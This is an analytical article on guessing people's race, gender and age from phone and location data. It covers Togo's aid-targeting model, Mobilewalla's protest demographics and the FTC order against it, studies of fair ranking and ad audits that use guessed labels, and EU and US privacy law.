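Togo's government used a phone-based model to decide who received emergency cash during the COVID-19 pandemic. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues trained the model to estimate wealth from phone records, using survey answers as labels (*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, 2022). In the rural programme, the model identified 47% of the people in the poorest 29%, while choosing whole districts would have reached 33% to 39% of them.

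The researchers then used a national survey to check for unequal errors. They found that the model was not systematically more likely to exclude poor women than poor men and created no significant exclusion errors for specific ethnic groups. These results are encouraging because they show that a model can have low recall overall without concentrating its misses on one group. None of the methods they compared selected every group exactly in proportion to its poverty, and selecting by district produced the largest differences.

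The gender result is weaker than it looks because the survey linked each household to a phone number but did not record which member used the phone. The wealth estimate for a woman's household may therefore have been based on her husband's or son's calls, which could hide a difference in how well the model works on women's own phones.

The check also covers only households with phone records. In rural Togo, 71% of men but only 33% of women owned a phone. If the model correctly identified 47% of poor phone owners of each gender, and poor people owned phones at these rates, it would find 33% of all poor rural men and 16% of all poor rural women. Phone sharing would narrow this gap somewhat, because people with their own SIM cards could register for the programme on a shared phone.

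## Who is harmed by wrong guesses, and who by right ones?

In June 2020, the data broker Mobilewalla published a breakdown by race, gender and age of people who had protested the killing of George Floyd. It had picked out 16,902 phones near protest sites in four cities between 29 and 31 May and guessed their owners' traits without asking them. BuzzFeed News called the accuracy of the analysis unclear, and Mobilewalla's *New Report Reveals Demographics of Black Lives Matter Protesters* (2020) gives no accuracy figure for any trait. The chief executive, Anindya Datta, told BuzzFeed News that staff were curious whether outside agitators were driving the protests.

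### A rough check on the protest figures

| City | Phones | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New York** | 8,152 | 76% | 13% |
| **Los Angeles** | 4,527 | 78% | 3% |
| **Minneapolis** | 2,357 | 85% | 11% |
| **Atlanta** | 1,866 | 76% | 18% |

Researchers Dana Fisher and Michael Heaney surveyed protesters in person a week later. Their volunteers approached every fifth person and collected answers from 195 people in New York, Washington and Los Angeles. White people made up 61% of respondents in New York and 53% in Los Angeles, according to an article preserved by News Sniffer, a site that tracks changes to news stories.

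If the survey reached about 65 people in each city, its margin of error was around 12 points, too small to explain the 25-point gap in Los Angeles. The crowds may have changed between the two weekends, but the Star-Telegram's *More white people are joining George Floyd protests* reports that they were becoming whiter, so the earlier crowds should have been less white than the survey found. Mobilewalla probably overstated the white share, at least in Los Angeles.

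One possible reason is the category. The release uses the label "white", but the full report used "Caucasian/Others", according to BuzzFeed News, so the category may include people whom the program couldn't place. Another possible reason is the method. The FTC alleges in its *Complaint* that the company helped determine protesters' race by checking which places of worship they had visited. An employee explained in an internal email that "African-American churches indicate you are likely black". This method misses every Black person who attends a different church or none.

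Suppose a crowd is 30% Black, and a program correctly identifies 40% of its Black members and wrongly labels 2% of everyone else as Black. It would report a crowd that is 13% Black, which is Mobilewalla's figure for New York. A perfect program would give the same figure for a crowd that really was 13% Black, so the published share means little without error rates for each group.

The age figures look odd too. In New York, 66% of protesters were supposedly aged 18 to 34 and 24% were 55 or over, which leaves only 10% aged 35 to 54. Protesters aged 55 or over seem unlikely to have outnumbered that middle group by more than two to one. A classifier that rarely assigns people to the middle bracket would produce this pattern.

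### What the FTC's order forbids

The complaint also alleges that Mobilewalla built custom audience segments of pregnant women and Hispanic churchgoers, and kept location data from advertising auctions even when it lost the bidding. Mobilewalla settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC approved the final order by four votes to one and issued it on 13 January 2025.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* restricts the use of some locations but does not directly ban guessing anyone's race:

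| Practice | Under the order |
|---|---|
| **Using visits to religious organisations, protests or places serving a racial or ethnic group in any product** | Forbidden |
| **Keeping personal data from advertising auctions for other purposes** | Forbidden |
| **Selling or disclosing location data that could reveal someone's home** | Forbidden |
| **Guessing race from a home location without disclosing the location** | Not forbidden, if the person consented to the use of the data |
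| **Using areas with a radius of at least 1,850 feet (564 metres)** | Outside the order's definition of location data |
| **Measuring the guesses' errors by group** | Not required |

The ban on sensitive locations also covers clinics, union offices, shelters and military sites, among others. Mobilewalla also had to delete old location data and any models and audience segments built from them, unless it could show that people had consented. There are exceptions, such as for data that no longer identify anyone.

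The order therefore rules out using church visits but still largely allows inference from home addresses. In the earlier invented city where both areas were 45% Black, adding church visits to home addresses raised recall for Black residents from 0% to 30%. In such a city, this privacy rule would make a classifier worse at recognising the Black minority.

The commissioners disagreed about whether sorting people by sensitive traits is harmful in itself. In statements published in the Federal Register, Chair Lina Khan defended the charge that selling segments based on such traits was unfair. Andrew Ferguson supported the charges about consent but objected to this one. He compared a broker to a private investigator, who may watch someone enter a church and sell the conclusion that the person practises that religion. In his view, the law governs how a company obtains data, and conclusions drawn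 from the data need the same consent as the data themselves. Melissa Holyoak, who voted against the order, argued that categories can also benefit people, so the FTC must weigh the harm and benefit of each practice.

### Targeting individuals

The argument for equal accuracy is that errors misdirect services, offers and planning. Jahani and colleagues, for instance, wanted to help aid agencies reach women, and a woman their model labelled as a man would not get a message about prenatal care. The opposing argument is that a more accurate classifier makes members of a minority easier to find, including for people who want to harm them. The FTC's complaint describes a group that used phone locations to identify by name a Catholic priest who had visited LGBTQ+-associated places, and better data would have made this easier.

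In the earlier example of a classifier with two cut-offs, 120 of 1,000 people belonged to a minority. With the most accurate cut-off, the classifier listed two people as members, one of them correctly. With the equal-recall cut-off, it listed 390, including 77 actual members. The second list would reach 76 more members if it were used to offer free health screening, but using it for harassment would expose those 76 as well as 312 more people who are not members.

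Whether low recall protects anyone depends on how the buyer uses the list, and a broker can sell the same list to buyers who use it differently.

Any protection that wrong guesses give is also uneven. A residence-based classifier misses people who live among other groups, and for Black voters, BISG's misses were concentrated in wealthy neighbourhoods. A Black person in a mostly Black neighbourhood remains easy to identify. The protection is also unlikely to last, because brokers keep collecting data. According to the FTC's complaint, Mobilewalla advertised more than five years of stored data and claimed that its long records helped it locate people's homes more accurately. A ban on making the list would protect someone worried about exposure better than a classifier that is bad at finding them.

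### Planning from totals

The argument for lower recall is much weaker in aggregate planning. A transport agency needs to know how many older people use a bus route, not which phones belong to them. If the classifier misses half of them, the agency may cut a service they depend on, and they gain nothing from being missed.

The agency can work with unequal recall as long as it knows the recall for each group, because it can then correct the totals, as Jahani and colleagues did for the share of women. A classifier with locally measured recalls of 60% and 80% is more useful here than one whose recalls are supposedly equal but unknown.

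Publishing only totals still leaves individuals exposed, though. Mobilewalla's protest report contained only percentages, but the company had to process data from individual phones to produce them. Datta said the company didn't plan to tell clients whether a person had attended a protest, but the FTC alleged that Mobilewalla had sold or transferred segments for purposes that included targeting people who took part in rallies and protests. An agency can reduce this risk by deleting the individual guesses once it has the totals, or by surveying a sample of passengers instead of making guesses.

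### Fair rankings with guessed labels

Checking other systems for bias is the use where wrong guesses can most easily defeat the purpose. Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, studied a method that LinkedIn had developed for ranking job candidates. If a group makes up a share $p_g$ of all candidates, the method requires that the first $k$ places include at least

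$$\lfloor p_g\,k\rfloor$$

of its members, where the brackets mean rounding down. A group that makes up 20% of the candidates must therefore get at least two of the top ten places. This works only if the method knows who belongs to which group.

Ghosh and colleagues tested it on three real rankings: 3,251 chess players, 3,308 startup founders and 1,115 equestrian athletes. The sources listed each person's gender. Three crowd workers judged each person's race from a photo, and the researchers used the majority's answer. They re-ranked each list once with these labels and then with guesses from names or faces. They measured each group's share of the top places and how much attention it would get if readers looked less at each successive place.

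With the original labels, the method made the rankings much more even. With guessed labels, the chess rankings were much less fair, and one set of guesses made them less fair than the unadjusted ranking. The program that made those guesses from names had labelled 15 white men and two Asian men as Hispanic, and three Hispanic men as white. The method then gave places meant for Hispanic men to men who weren't Hispanic, so Hispanic men had a smaller share of the top places than before the re-ranking. Among the founders, all five people the programs labelled as Hispanic men were white or Asian.

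An operator might not notice any of this, because the guessed labels would show the right number of Hispanic men near the top and the standard measure of ranking quality hardly changed.

The number of misclassified people is small, and the benchmark for race is a stranger's judgement. But simulations with random scores showed the same general pattern: fairness improved as the guesses became more accurate, and inaccurate guesses sometimes did more harm than leaving the ranking unchanged. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that developers should not use guessed traits in fair-ranking methods unless the guesses are extremely accurate. None of the location-based classifiers described earlier is close to that accurate for race.

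### Ad audits that miss bias

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann examined a different check, in which outside auditors test whether a platform shows job or housing adverts unequally. The auditors run two adverts at the same time to the same audience, half of it Black and half white. One advert is neutral, and the other is one that a biased platform might show mostly to white people. If $s_1$ is the Black share of people who saw the possibly biased advert and $s_2$ the Black share for the neutral one, the measured skew is

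$$D=s_2-s_1$$

Both adverts face the same competition from other advertisers and the same mix of users online, so a difference between them points to the platform's algorithm.

Auditors often have to guess race to build the audience. Imana and colleagues took their error rates from BISG's guesses about North Carolina voters, where 49.7% of the people BISG labelled Black were Black, as were 14.4% of those it labelled white. The true Black share therefore differs by about 35 percentage points between the two halves of the audience, instead of the 100 that correct labels would give, and the measured skew shrinks in roughly the same proportion. Imana and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, guessed labels always understate a real skew and never create a skew on average where none exists.

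Suppose the platform shows an advert to Black people 13% less often than the neutral rate and to white people 13% more often. The skew is 6.5 percentage points when measured with true labels, but about 2.2 points with these guessed labels, which an auditor could easily dismiss as chance.

The researchers then simulated audits over a range of skews. With an audience of 10,000, of whom about 650 saw each advert, an audit with guessed labels missed many skews that an audit with true labels would have detected. In the largest skew it missed, the platform showed the advert to Black people about 41% less often than to white people. The range of missed skews was narrower with larger audiences.

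Their correction uses the known error rates and the number of viewers labelled Black and white to estimate how often the platform showed the advert to people who really were Black or white. It then estimates how many viewers truly belonged to each group and repeats the significance test on those numbers. In the simulations, this detected the skews that the uncorrected audit had missed.

The correction magnifies random variation along with the skew. The simulations covered only expected results, and the significance test treats the corrected numbers as if they were direct counts. A rough calculation for the 10,000-person audience suggests that the corrected test would falsely detect bias in an unbiased platform about one time in five, instead of the intended one in 20. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model variance and leave it to future work. Until variance is modeled, the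 correction is safer for estimating the size of a skew than for deciding whether one exists.

In both studies, wrong guesses harm the people the check was meant to protect, so low recall has no obvious benefit for them. The studies reach different practical conclusions because an audit can work with group totals and known error rates, while LinkedIn's method has to rank individual candidates, and correcting the totals doesn't show which of two candidates is Hispanic.

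### When not to assign a label

Keeping the probabilities works well when the user can act on them directly. Suppose a clinic's letter costs £1 to send and is worth £10 if it reaches someone in the intended group. The clinic should write to everyone with a probability above 10%, but a program that labels only people above 50% would leave out most of those people. Calibrated probabilities also give good headcounts, but Pipal and colleagues found that they can badly understate differences between groups.

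Probabilities are less suitable for rankings. Ghosh and colleagues note that a method based on probabilities could be fair only on average over many rankings. They consider this acceptable for online dating but not for hiring, where a single shortlist may decide who gets the job. Probabilities do not help at the final stage of Imana and colleagues' audits, because the platform reports only totals for the people who saw each advert.

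Abstaining from doubtful guesses makes sense when an analyst can choose whom to study, as an auditor can when building a test audience. When Imana and colleagues raised BISG's cut-off from 50% to 70%, the share of white people among those labelled Black fell from 47% to 38%. But a higher cut-off leaves a smaller pool of people, whose names are unusually typical of their group. A transport planner can't leave out passengers with uncertain labels, because they still need buses.

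Asking people directly is usually the best option for checking bias, and often for planning too, because a sample is enough. The answers also show how often a classifier is wrong about each group, which is needed to correct its results. Ghosh and colleagues note that the answer options limit which groups can benefit, and that people may refuse to answer if they fear misuse. They argue that, in such cases, designers should seriously consider whether an algorithm should rank people at all.

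Self-reports can also measure the wrong thing. Airbnb uses perceived race to study discrimination by hosts, because a host reacts to a guest's name and photo, not to an answer on a form. For most uses of location data, how people describe themselves is the better standard.

### The law in late 2026

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data "revealing racial or ethnic origin" belong to a special category that companies may not process without explicit consent or another specific exception. Gender and age are ordinary personal data. The EU's Court of Justice interprets the special category broadly. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, it held that a spouse's name counts as special category data if it indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that the restriction applies whether or not the information revealed is correct.

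A broker that labels an identifiable person as Black is therefore very likely handling special-category data, even if the guess is wrong. It is less clear whether the same applies to a location trace that nobody has used to guess race, or to a 30% probability taken from a neighbourhood's census figures. Neither legal case was about location data.

The EU AI Act bans systems that categorise individuals from biometric data to infer their race, religion, political opinions or certain other traits, but not gender or age. The ban, which has applied since February 2025, probably doesn't cover location data. The Act defines biometric data as data produced by technical processing of someone's "physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics", and gives faces and fingerprints as examples. A lawyer could argue that a daily routine is a behavioural characteristic, but this would stretch the definition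 a long way. A program that guessed race from the faces in geotagged photos would be a much clearer violation.

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The FTC relies on its power to stop unfair or deceptive practices, as it did with Mobilewalla, and its orders bind only the companies they name. A 2024 federal law bars data brokers from passing sensitive data about Americans, including precise locations and data revealing race, to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

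About 20 states have general privacy laws, most of which treat both precise location and data revealing racial or ethnic origin as sensitive. Many require companies to get consent before using such data, while California lets people limit its use. Maryland bans the sale of sensitive data even with consent. Colorado's rules explicitly cover sensitive traits inferred from other data, which is close to Ferguson's view that conclusions need the same consent as the data behind them. State laws typically count location data as precise only if it places someone within a radius of 1,750 or 1,850 feet. A ZIP code usually doesn't meet that definition, but a guess about race based on one may still count as sensitive.

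The GDPR, the EU AI Act and New York City's law on automated hiring tools do not specifically require the maker of a location-based demographic classifier to measure its errors by group. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, but does not set a separate test of accuracy for each group. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but those duties do not yet apply, and such a classifier isn't automatically high-risk. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain audits by race and sex, but the audits compare how often the tools select or favourably score each group, not how often the tools are wrong.

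The FTC's 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, over face recognition in shops, required the company to assess whether errors in any future biometric surveillance system would vary by race, gender or age. The agency's order against Mobilewalla has no equivalent requirement. It requires tests at least every six months, but only to verify that the company isn't using or selling sensitive location data.

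False claims about equal accuracy can also break the law. In December 2024, the FTC accused IntelliVision, a maker of face-recognition software, of deceiving customers by claiming "zero gender or racial bias" when its error rates differed substantially between groups. Ferguson supported the charge, but wrote that he was not voting to define "unbiased" as having equal error rates. If a broker publishes no error rates and makes no claim about bias, the FTC has no such claim to check.
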